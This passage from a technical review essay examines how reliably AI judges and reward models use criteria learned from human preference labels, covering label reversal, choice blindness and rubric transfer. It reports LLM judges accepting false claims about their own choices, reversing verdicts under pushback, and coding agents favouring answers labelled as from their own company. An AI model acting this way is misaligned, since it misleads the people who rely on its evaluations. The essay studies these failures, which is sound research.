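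Psychologists have a partial remedy for biases specific to one data source. Employers sometimes select staff by asking applicants about their background and experience, but an answer that predicts success in one organization may not predict it in another. Rothstein et al. (1990) used samples from several organizations to select only questions that worked adequately across them, and tested the final scoring key on about 11,000 people. A developer could likewise keep only criteria that predict labels in several preference datasets. This would remove a criterion that favours flippant jokes, but would probably keep one that favours headings and bullet points, because Movva and colleagues found that structured formatting predicted preferences consistently across datasets.

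## Do AI judges find reasons for whatever label they are shown?

One direct test for rationalization is to give the criterion writer a pair with its real label, give it the same pair with the label reversed in a new conversation, and check whether its two reasons are equally plausible.

### The label reversal test

Take the seasons pair again. With A as the chosen response, the writer will probably credit A with naming the tilt of the Earth's axis. With B as the chosen response, it could do any of the following:

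- report that the label looks wrong
- turn its reason around and write "gives distance from the sun as the cause", which is a terrible criterion but obviously so
- find some other virtue in B, such as "covers the topic in depth under clear headings"

Only the last of these is rationalization, and it is the hardest to spot because the criterion looks sensible on its own. A developer could score the test by measuring how often the writer produces a sensible-looking criterion that leads a judge to the marked response, once with real labels and once with reversed ones. The closer the two rates are, the less evidence the reasons provide about which response is better.

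A high pass rate is hard to interpret unless the test also includes reversed labels. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), 87% of rubrics passed a consistency filter at the first attempt, and fewer than 4% still failed after up to five revisions. The paper takes this as a sign of a stable process, but a model that could justify any label would pass just as often. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale is evidence that a model can write rationales but not of how it reached its decision. *C2* (2026) found that low-quality rubrics can also do harm, making a judge less accurate than it is with no rubric.

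Two studies have run parts of the test. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared a model's rationales about whether an image is persuasive, written with and without the correct label. They were about 92% similar, so the label seems to change little when the model already agrees with it. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) gives an example in which a model had to explain a wrong label. The rationale was repetitive, chaotic and wrong about the text. This is some evidence that models can't justify every label equally well, but it may not apply to a choice between two decent essays, where there is no definite right answer.

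Of the larger experiments below, only the tests of Inverse Constitutional AI have a model write criteria. The others test how people and AI judges explain a verdict.

### Choice blindness in people

In 2005, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choices they had not made, an effect called choice blindness.

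Wu tried the same trick on annotators. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four of those ten times, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. It didn't show the other response, so participants had to rely on memory.

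Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

But most of the justifications were not like this one:

| Justification after a swap | Share |
| --- | --- |
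| Objects that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Gives reasons that fit the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gives reasons that fit the rejected response on the page | 21.0% |
| Is too vague to fit either ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

People clearly made up reasons for the rejected response about a fifth of the time, and more often seemed to describe the one they remembered. Language models did most of the sorting, with manual checks, so the boundaries between categories are approximate. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps without saying so. Eleven objected at least once, and nine others who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

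These results don't show that preference labels are wrong, since annotation platforms don't swap people's choices and Wu's swaps came after the participants had chosen. They are more worrying for anyone who hopes to supply the missing reasons by asking annotators to write them down afterwards. Even without the swaps, a justification like "Good response. I like it" would not help a criterion writer.

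### Choice blindness in AI judges

Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then replied as if the model had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. A model that accepted the claim could contradict itself completely. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first dismissed a response as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused, clear and relevant.

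For some models, the resistance depended on having their own explanation in the conversation. When Wu cut the first reply to a single letter, acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false claim, perhaps by rereading the responses, and one model did better without its reasoning. Models were also more likely to accept a false claim when their original choice had disagreed with the human label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference.

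Open disagreement was far more effective than misattribution at getting models to switch their choice. When the message correctly named the model's choice but insisted that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) also found that later conversation can change a judge's verdict even when the material it is judging stays the same.

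A criterion writer is in a weaker position than these judges in one respect, because it has made no choice of its own and so has no earlier reply that could contradict the label. But somebody else's label may influence a model less than a choice it believes it made. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tend to stick to an answer presented as their own. When the answer supposedly came from another model, they changed their minds 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). This probably gives the criterion writer little protection, because it is instructed to explain the label rather than evaluate it.

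### Swapped labels and reward models

Wu's last experiment shows what happens after wrong labels enter training, though it involves no explanations. The reward models trained on partly swapped labels had lost little accuracy at first. To test whether they were still useful, Wu had them pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the unaltered labels then scored the picks.

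Choosing the best of many responses raised that score by 0.335 when Wu swapped no labels. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels and was effectively zero at 50%. Yet even the worst reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

At 50%, accuracy had also fallen to chance, so an ordinary check would have caught the damage. The range below 50% is more concerning, because accuracy looks nearly normal there while the picks are already getting worse. Training on learned criteria calls for the same caution, because a rubric's scores will rise as a model learns to satisfy it, whether or not the criteria came from correct labels.

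### Labels that name the source

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether a judge's verdict and explanation change when only a label changes. The labels name the supposed writer of a summary, either an LLM or traditional software that extracts sentences from the document. The labels don't indicate which summary won, so the study tests how judges respond to an irrelevant cue, not how they explain a preference.

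Most of the comparisons used two versions of a summary by the same LLM, so that there was little real difference to find. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs under these conditions:

- **Blind**: no labels.
- **True**: the standard labels, with the first summary credited to an LLM and the second to traditional software. (For these pairs an LLM had written both.)
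- **Flipped**: the labels change places.
- **Placebo**: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no information.
- **Reveal-after**: the judge decides with flipped labels, then learns the true ones.

Each judge also judged the summaries in three ways. In the first, it gave a direct verdict with a short explanation. In the second, it reasoned about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it followed a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, which has the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, before giving any verdict. The judge then scores the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them, and the summary with the highest total wins.

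The main measure of a change in verdict is the label-directed shift:

shift = max(0, share choosing the favoured summary with labels − share choosing it without)

For example, when Gemma-2-9B reasoned by criteria, it chose the first summary in 97 of 1,000 blind comparisons and in 680 with true labels, a shift of 0.583. Another measure divides this shift by the sum of the increases across all verdicts. Choices of the second summary rose by 0.042 and ties fell, so the result is 0.583/(0.583 + 0.042), or 0.93.

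The table averages the paper's counts over the five judges. The remaining verdicts were ties or choices of the second summary.

| Share choosing the first summary | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct verdict | 51% | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| Reasoning by criteria | 14% | 79% | 78% | 58% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Tapwal and colleagues conclude that reasoning by criteria can make a judge more susceptible to labels. With true labels, the average shift was 64 percentage points for judges that reasoned by criteria and 42 for judges that gave direct verdicts. However, the direct judges never declared a tie, so they started near 50% and could shift by only about 49 points. After seeing the labels, they also chose the first summary more often than the judges that reasoned by criteria.

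A better comparison comes from a test in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, because the direct judges' verdicts had plenty of room to shift. The share of verdicts favoring the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points for direct judges and by 9 to 14 for judges that reasoned by criteria. The explanations echoed the padding in 30% to 55% of direct verdicts and 48% to 70% of the others. A more confident tone had similar effects. A criterion like completeness may give the judge an acceptable-sounding reason to reward length. The effect is modest and the paper reports no confidence intervals, but it suggests that written criteria alone are not much of a safeguard.

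The results of the flipped condition are confusing, though it should be the most informative one. If the "LLM" label moved to the second summary, a judge that followed labels should have switched to that summary, but the judges kept choosing the first. Under the paper's definitions, these choices count as movement against the label, while the appendix describes them as following it. The reveal-after results don't help much. Judges without the locked notes changed their verdicts at least 75% of the time when they learned the true labels, which is odd if they had mostly favoured the same summary under both sets of labels. They may have changed just because they were told that the labels were wrong.

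The results on explanations are also mixed. To measure how far an explanation changes when the verdict doesn't, Tapwal and colleagues turn the two explanations into embeddings and calculate

change = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The reported values are about 0.75 to 0.81, which is suspiciously high because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on this scale. The share of explanations whose wording leaned towards the label is more believable. It was about 43% for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than about 10% for the other three judges.

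Proof-Before-Preference almost eliminated the shifts in verdict, mainly because the judges called about 89% of the pairs ties. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would also look perfectly robust. When Tapwal and colleagues compared LLM summaries with extracted ones, which were clearly worse, the LLM summaries won at least 97% of the comparisons. They don't report those results separately for each judging protocol, so it is unclear how well Proof-Before-Preference detects real differences.

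*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) also supports settling the evidence before the verdict. It studied reasoning models as they checked solutions that had a correct answer but a flawed argument. The models often solved the problem themselves, confirmed the answer, and then missed the flaw or invented a justification for it. In criterion writing, the closest thing to locked notes is CDRRM's profiling stage, which also can prevent rationalization only if the model that writes the profiles doesn't know the label.

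Newer and stronger systems still respond to labels that name a source. In *Value Leakage* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex were asked to pick the best of several answers, which all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Both agents favoured answers labelled as coming from a more capable model or from their own company. A mild instruction to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, and a strict one removed it in both. A developer can't use this remedy on a criterion writer, because its task is to explain the label.

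### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis and colleagues limit the list of criteria in Inverse Constitutional AI to a maximum length, *n*. The method works in five steps:

1. A model reads one pair at a time, with its label, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It does this with two prompts. One is neutral. The other says that the annotator was looking for bad responses, and asks for rules that select for a bad trait.
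2. The method groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. A judge applies each surviving rule to the training pairs. It votes for one response in each pair, or for neither if the rule isn't relevant.
5. The method discards rules that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*, usually five.

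The ranking favours broad rules. A rule that applies to 60 pairs and is right on 36 scores 12, while one that applies to 10 and is right on 9 scores 8.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences, with the original labels and with every label reversed. In each run, GPT-4o wrote criteria from 65 pairs and then used them to judge 65 others. The table gives its average agreement with the labels over six runs:

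| Labels | Without criteria | With learned criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the label reversal test. The criteria reproduced reversed labels almost as well as original ones, and the two-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Their accuracy on held-out pairs therefore did essentially nothing to show which set of labels had been reversed. Without criteria, GPT-4o disagreed with 73% of the reversed labels. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for writing the criteria and 324 for testing them, agreement with reversed labels still rose from 33.8% without criteria to 61.5% with them.

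The prompt that asks for bad traits could have inflated agreement with the reversed labels, since it implies that the chosen response is worse. But agreement was still 65.9% when the researchers used only a neutral prompt and asked for one rule at a time.

The selection steps mattered much more. When the researchers chose rules at random instead of testing and filtering them, agreement with the reversed labels fell to 40.8%, so GPT-4o was still mostly following its own preferences. Most of the reversal came from the filter, because it also checked the rules against the reversed labels. Filtering makes criteria fit the labels more closely, so it makes the criteria worse when the labels are systematically wrong.

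The result also depends on the judge. With the same GPT-4o criteria, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with only 39.5% of the reversed labels, barely more than its 35.9% without the criteria. Clifford and colleagues argue that a score like this measures the criteria and the judge together. The weaker judge rejected many of the reversed labels partly because it couldn't follow instructions that went against its preferences, and developers shouldn't count on a stronger model having the same limitation.

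The experiment differs from the label reversal test because Findeis and colleagues reversed every label, which left a consistent pattern for the criteria to describe, like a taste that all the annotators share. If they had reversed a random half of the labels, no list of criteria could have predicted the held-out ones better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that the method will follow a systematic error, but not how readily a model invents a reason for a single misclick. Nobody in these studies gave a criterion writer the same pair with each label in turn and compared the reasons.

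The lists themselves give some idea of what the writer does. Among the published criteria from reversed labels are these:

- "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic"
- "lacks depth in analysis"
- "lists key takeaways clearly and concisely"
- "maintains consistency in classification"

The first two criteria are obviously bad enough that a person reading them would realize something was wrong with the labels. The last two could appear in any sensible rubric, and one of the lists from the original labels includes "uses consistent category naming", which is nearly the same as the last criterion. Rationalization would look like this, but the overlap doesn't prove that the writer drew the same reason from opposite labels on one pair, because the lists come from random samples of the data.

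### When following the labels is right

Whether following reversed labels is a fault depends on what the criteria are for. Inverse Constitutional AI is meant to describe a dataset, and for that purpose the results are a success. A model that never wrote criteria favoring worse responses would be useless for finding annotators' biases. When Findeis and colleagues applied the method to real preference data, one of the criteria was "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57.1% of the labels it applied to in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. This criterion is a useful warning about the data, but using it as a reward would train a model to pad its answers.

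Following the labels is also right when people legitimately want different things. Findeis and colleagues studied two groups of PRISM participants with unusual preferences. The criteria learned from the first group's labels mostly favoured concise answers and matched 77.2% of that group's choices. Those learned from the second group's labels often favoured more detail and matched only 50.0% of the first group's choices. The comparison favours the first list because it was tested on the same pairs it was learned from. Neither group was wrong, and a method that applied one standard of quality to both would have misdescribed at least one of them.

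If the aim is to find quality, the same flexibility is a fault, because the finished criteria can hide evidence that the labels were wrong. Without criteria, GPT-4o disagreed with 73% of the reversed labels, a strong hint that they were wrong, but most of that disagreement disappeared once the model had criteria to follow. A developer could check for such disagreement by comparing the labels with a judge's unaided verdicts before writing any criteria. But unusual tastes would also produce disagreement. GPT-4o without criteria disagreed with 42% of the first PRISM group's choices, and a developer couldn't tell from that number whether the group liked short answers or chose badly.

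## Do learned criteria carry over to new pairs and other judges?

A reason invented to justify one label should not help predict the label of the next pair. If "keeps to a single short paragraph" predicts the winner in thousands of pairs that were not used to write or filter it, it must describe something real about the labels, even if that is only a taste the annotators share. If the criterion also works with a different judge, that is evidence that its wording carries the information and doesn't depend on an interpretation shared only by the writer and its usual judge.

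However, a capable judge can achieve the same success while ignoring the criteria. Suppose a strong judge reads a set of learned criteria and picks the labelled winner in 85% of new pairs. If it would have picked the winner in 84% without them, the criteria improved its agreement with the labels by only one percentage point. *Rationale Matters* (2026), a paper on judging answers about images, defines a transferable rubric as one with which an independent evaluator "can also arrive at the correct preference". Even an empty rubric could meet that definition if the evaluator were good enough to find the correct preference unaided.

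A convincing transfer experiment needs two controls: the same judge with no criteria, and the same judge with irrelevant criteria, such as ones selected for a different prompt. The second control is needed because any checklist might make a judge read more carefully or distract it.

### The same judge without criteria

Support Vector Rubrics provides the best evidence that learned criteria can change a judge's verdicts for the better. Sun and colleagues built their bank of criteria with GPT-OSS-120B, froze it, and gave it to four other judges. The table shows accuracy on RubricBench:

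| Judge | No criteria | Learned criteria | Criteria the judge wrote from the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 82.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 77.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 80.3 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 82.4 | 57.6 |

These judges' own preferences barely beat guessing on these pairs, so those preferences alone can't explain the 80%. The last column is a partial control for the effect of having a checklist. Judges that wrote their own checklist averaged 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for judges with none, so a checklist doesn't help by itself. The criteria are also hard to ignore, because the judge rates the responses on only one criterion at a time and a weighted sum of the ratings decides the winner.

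Criteria have much less room to help strong judges on ordinary pairs than they do on RubricBench's difficult pairs. With the criteria from *Auto-Rubric*, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 95.81% on RewardBench, a gain of only 1.20 points. Criteria from human labels and from GPT-4's labels also gave average scores within 1.2 points of each other. The paper takes this as a sign that the method extracts general principles, but the scores would also be close if they depended mostly on the judge rather than the criteria.

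*Auto-Rubric as Reward* tested one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with rubrics written by different models. The judge's accuracy in predicting human preferences between images was 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 79.2% with its own. Rubrics from unrelated models helped, so the benefit can't come entirely from a shared family bias. But no set of rubrics raised accuracy by more than 3.3 points, and the judge's own may have worked best either because it writes better rubrics or because it interprets its own wording better.

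A result can be almost impossible to interpret without a no-criteria control. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a rubric writer with one small judge and tested it with three others. Qwen3-8B scored 62.4% on RewardBench 2 with the trained rubrics and 39.7% with rubrics from a model that had only been prompted to write them. In *C2*'s experiments, the same model scored 69.7% on that benchmark with no rubric. The two papers set up the benchmark differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the trained rubrics may have been less harmful than the prompted ones and still no better than using no rubric. The gains in *EvoLM* were also smaller for judges from other model families, at 3.4 points for OLMo-3-7B on RewardBench 2 and 11.1 for Mistral-7B on JudgeBench.

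### Irrelevant criteria

Criteria that are irrelevant to the task can still affect judges' verdicts. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared hand-written checks with generated ones, using the same judges and responses. The choice of rubric affected the verdicts more than the choice of judge did, and the paper attributes the extra strictness of some rubrics to task-irrelevant requirements.

Because irrelevant criteria can lower a judge's score, comparing learned criteria only with irrelevant ones can make the learned ones look more helpful than they are. If a judge scores 80% with no criteria, 70% with irrelevant ones and 80% with learned ones, the learned criteria haven't improved its score, but a developer who tested only against irrelevant criteria would report a ten-point gain.

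*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether a rubric's wording contains a signal about the verdict even without the responses. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* cites a finding that it does on two benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. Some of this signal is harmless, because a demanding criterion fails most responses and so its wording should predict a fail. The signal matters less when a judge compares two responses, since the same criterion applies to both.

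### Good rubrics, bad rubrics and the right to refuse

*C2* tests directly whether judges respond to what a rubric contains. Its authors trained two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to judge pairs, then tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected response has the more attractive style. For each pair they calculated

Δ = probability of the labelled response with a rubric − the same probability without it

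Most rubrics that the models wrote for themselves had a Δ close to zero. For Tulu3, the rubrics with a clear effect pushed it away from the label more often than towards it.

The judges might have been ignoring their rubrics, or the rubrics might have been too bland to affect the judgments. To test these explanations, the researchers generated five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 rate each from 1 to 5. They selected 300 pairs with at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad one (rated 1 or 2).

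| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

This result shows that judges follow rubrics, including bad ones. It is weaker evidence that the good rubrics described quality, because GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, so a clever rationalization of the label would also have earned a high rating.

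To train a better judge, the researchers needed many examples of rubrics that help and rubrics that mislead. They measured how far a model leaned towards the labelled response:

margin = log(probability of the labelled response) − log(probability of the other)

If the model gives the labelled response a probability of 0.6, the margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 raises the margin to 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers the probability to 0.3 lowers the margin to −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers the probability to 0.55 counts as neither helpful nor misleading, because the verdict is still right.

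The model wrote 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For 4,903 of the pairs (98%) with Tulu3 and 4,648 (93%) with Qwen3, at least one rubric led the model to the labelled response and at least one led it to the other. If a judge is this easily swayed, a consistency filter that allows many attempts could accept a rubric that rationalizes almost any label. These are small models, and stronger judges are probably harder to sway.

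The finished judge first decides whether a rubric is helpful or misleading. If it decides on misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric. The researchers tested this by mixing the good and bad rubrics for the 300 pairs in five proportions, from 9:1 to 1:9. The extremes were:

| Judge | 90% good rubrics | 10% good rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu3, must use the rubric | 53% | 39% |
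| Tulu3, may reject it | 51% | 46% |
| Qwen3, must use the rubric | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3, may reject it | 76% | 70% |

The judges that could reject rubrics were far more stable, although Tulu3 did slightly worse when nearly all the rubrics were good, probably because it rejected some useful ones. Rejection doesn't explain all of the stability. With mostly bad rubrics, the new Qwen3 judge still beat the 61% that the old one scored without any rubric, so the extra training must have improved its judging in other ways. The benefit was modest on three complete benchmarks, where replacing the new judge with one that couldn't assess rubrics lowered the average score by 1.8 points for Tulu3 and 2.3 for Qwen3.

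A judge that is allowed to reject a rubric is safer to use, but its accuracy is worse evidence about the criteria, because it decides without the rubric whenever it rejects one. A developer testing whether the criteria transfer should report how often the judge rejected them and separately score the pairs where it did not.

Tulu3's average over four benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 70.4% with rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B, but this gain calls for caution for a different reason. Qwen3-32B had read both responses before writing the rubrics, so they could have passed its verdict on to Tulu3. For example, the criterion "Names the tilt of the Earth's axis" strongly hints at which answer should win if only one of them names it. Support Vector Rubrics avoids this problem because it selects criteria from the prompt alone.

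### Who makes the decision?

Clifford and colleagues learned principles with Inverse Constitutional AI and separately examined its three roles of proposing principles, applying them and combining the results into a verdict. They tested six language models on three sets of human preferences (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena), giving 18 combinations. For each combination, they selected the 30 principles whose majority vote best reproduced the training labels.

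They also tried a refinement. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs, drops the ones that rarely apply or often fail, and has a model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing where they succeeded and failed. The average accuracies were:

| How the principles become a verdict | Training pairs | New pairs | New pairs, after refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A language model reads the list and decides | 66.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
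| Majority vote of the principles | 69.5 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 65.2 | 60.1 | 62.5 |

The majority vote was nearly nine points less accurate on new pairs than on the training pairs because some principles had been selected for matching the training labels by chance. Choosing principles for their combined vote beat taking the best-scoring ones by 3.7 points on the training pairs, but did 1.2 points worse on new pairs. Still, 60.7% accuracy on new pairs is better than guessing, so the lists are not pure rationalization.

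The judge's 64.5% is harder to interpret. Random label errors would lower the score of even a perfect list, so a low score alone doesn't show that the list is poor. Clifford and colleagues also never ran the judges without the principles. In the original tests of Inverse Constitutional AI, GPT-4o matched 72.6% of AlpacaEval labels with no criteria, while Clifford and colleagues report 64.1% for the same model with AlpacaEval's 30 principles. The samples were different and small (128 test pairs in the later study), but the comparison gives no reason to think that the principles helped. The 64.5% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the annotators' reasoning the list explains.

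The majority vote gained 3.9 points, so refinement mattered more than the small rise to 65.5% suggests. The vote is a fairer measure of the principles because it can use only what they contribute. After refinement, the results seem to depend more on the principles and less on the judge. Some of the refined principles are suspiciously flexible, though. One favours complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", which could justify choosing either the longer or the shorter answer.

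Before refinement, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of new pairs. When they disagree, exactly one of them matches the label, so we can calculate from the averages how often the judge was right in those cases. It was right in about 57% of the disagreements. After refinement, agreement rose to 78.4%, and the judge was right in about 52% of the remaining disagreements. It still differed from the vote on one pair in five, with almost no benefit, and the list of criteria can't fully explain its verdicts on those pairs.

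In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested what judges do when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. They withheld the answers and told judges only which one was better on each of five criteria. In a conflict, where each answer won on at least one criterion, the judge had to report that the rubric didn't decide, and the instructions banned counting criteria. Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, handled every clear win and every tie correctly, but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, 577 of these choices stayed with the same answer, which was always the one that won on more criteria.

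With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't make up for a rubric that doesn't rank its criteria. When GPT-6.1-sol judged actual responses with such a rubric, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases where the criteria conflicted, and in 119 of those it never mentioned the priority it had relied on. Someone reading the rubric afterwards couldn't tell that the judge had valued, say, completeness over brevity.

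### Does a criterion mean the same thing to every reader?

Models may also apply the same written principle inconsistently. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 principles. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured in 72% to 73% of cases. When one model applied the same principles twice, its judgments matched 80.5% of the time.

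The second figure shows that most of the disagreement comes from models' own inconsistency rather than from different readings of the principles. The models fall 27 or 28 points short of perfect agreement, and a single model's inconsistency would account for nearly 20 of those points. Agreement also varied widely by model. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time on the unrefined principles, about as often as an average model agrees with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed 65% to 67% of the time. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the better models may also be more consistent with themselves. Still, the results suggest that capable models read most principles in roughly the same way, and that many principles are too vague for any model to apply reliably.

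People also disagree about how to apply criteria. In MultiPref, four people rated each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied one rule to these ratings, under which a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of the other three people. A list can therefore name the right criteria and still fail to explain a label, because the annotator judged the responses differently on those criteria than other people did.

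### Many lists fit the same labels

Clifford and colleagues use PRISM to illustrate that different lists can reproduce the same labels about equally well. DeepSeek v3.1 learned principles about relationships and feelings, such as showing "understanding of the user's concern". GPT-4o-mini's list was more about managing the conversation and giving practical advice. When each model judged new pairs by its own list, DeepSeek matched 65.7% of the labels and GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%.

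Because the control is missing, both models might have scored about 66% with any list or none, although the result is usually taken to mean that the data support several explanations. The majority votes offer some support for the first reading, since DeepSeek's principles reached 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's only 60.8%. With 400 test pairs, that gap could be chance. If it is real, one list was better than the other and using the judge masked the difference. Testing one judge with each list and with no list would help to settle the question.

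Some of the principles are so specific that they can hardly be anyone's general reasons. GPT-4o-mini's list includes giving "practical cashflow management advice" and not "mentioning previous recipe failures". The clearest case is DeepSeek's unrefined list for AlpacaEval, where the results are what we would expect if the principles were reasons made up for individual pairs. On average, its principles were right in 88% of the training cases they applied to, but the median principle applied to only 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of the 520. On new pairs, average accuracy fell to 59%, and the median principle didn't apply to any.

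### Training on flipped labels

Another way to test transfer is to corrupt the training labels deliberately. If a judge merely learns to justify its training labels, it should get worse on clean pairs as those labels get worse. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *PaTaRM* with a judge that scores each response out of ten, using a fixed criterion, such as usefulness, and a few criteria it writes for that response. During training, the judge scores both responses in a pair several times, and each score for the chosen response earns a reward if it beats the rejected response's average.

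They compared it with a standard reward model of the Bradley–Terry type, which gives each response a single score *s* and learns from the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s<sub>A</sub>* − *s<sub>B</sub>*)</sup>)

The researchers flipped some of the labels at random and retrained both models. With 10% to 20% flipped, the standard model's best accuracy on RewardBench fell, while PaTaRM's best was higher than with clean labels. With 50% flipped, the standard model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped at first and then recovered.

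Jian and colleagues attribute the surprising improvement to mild noise, which they argue breaks up shortcuts, such as rewarding superficial patterns, and forces the model to reason more deeply. This explanation is doubtful because random flips weaken every feature's link to the labels in the same proportion. If 20% of labels flip, a length rule that matched 70% of them now matches 62%, and a quality rule that matched 75% now matches 65%. Each rule has lost 40% of its lead over the 50% expected from guessing, so the noise adds no incentive to learn the quality rule instead.

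The standard model's results don't fit the explanation either. With clean labels, the 8B version scored 56.2% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which penalizes superficial judging, compared with 62.8% for the underlying model before training. It had apparently learned shortcuts. If noise disrupts shortcuts, it should have helped this model, but it made the model worse. Jian and colleagues could reply that a model with a single score has no deeper reasoning to use instead. A direct test would measure whether mild noise improves PaTaRM on those hard pairs, but the noise experiments use only RewardBench.

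A duller explanation is that noise slows training down and so delays overfitting. The paper gives the accuracy of an ordinary comparison judge, trained without PaTaRM's scoring method, at several stages:

| Labels flipped | Start | Step 64 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 81.4 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| 20% | 81.4 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| 50% | 81.4 | 51.7 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

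The judge with 20% noise was behind for most of the run and overtook the other judge only after the other's score had started to decline. Their best scores differ by 0.07 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.48 across repeated runs of PaTaRM on this benchmark. Comparing the highest point of each curve also favours whichever curve fluctuates more. The safest conclusion is that 20% random noise did little lasting harm to this judge.

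The recovery at 50% can't come from the labels, which at that level contain no information about preferences. Jian and colleagues attribute it partly to averaging over several scores and partly to a ranking ability the model kept from an earlier stage of training. But Qwen3-8B scored 78.1% on RewardBench before their training and 78.3% after that earlier stage, so most of the remaining ability probably came from the original model. The ordinary comparison judge started with similar abilities and lost them, which suggests that PaTaRM's scoring method protects a model from bad labels. It is less clear whether writing its own criteria also protects it. On clean labels, PaTaRM averaged 80.4% with only the fixed criteria, 81.2% with only the criteria it wrote and 81.4% with both. The noise experiments don't include a version without the criteria it wrote.

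## How can differential item functioning expose a criterion that measures something else?

A criterion can predict the labels of new pairs, work with several judges, and still reward length instead of quality. Similarly, a maths question with a long story can partly measure reading, so students who are new to the language may get it wrong more often than fluent readers who are equally good at maths.

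Testing for differential item functioning (DIF) is the standard way to look for this problem. An item has DIF when members of two groups have different chances of passing it despite matching on the trait the test should measure. For criteria, the groups are kinds of response, such as long and short, and the trait is quality. A criterion has DIF by length if a long response is more likely to pass than an equally good short one.

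### Why a gap in pass rates is not enough

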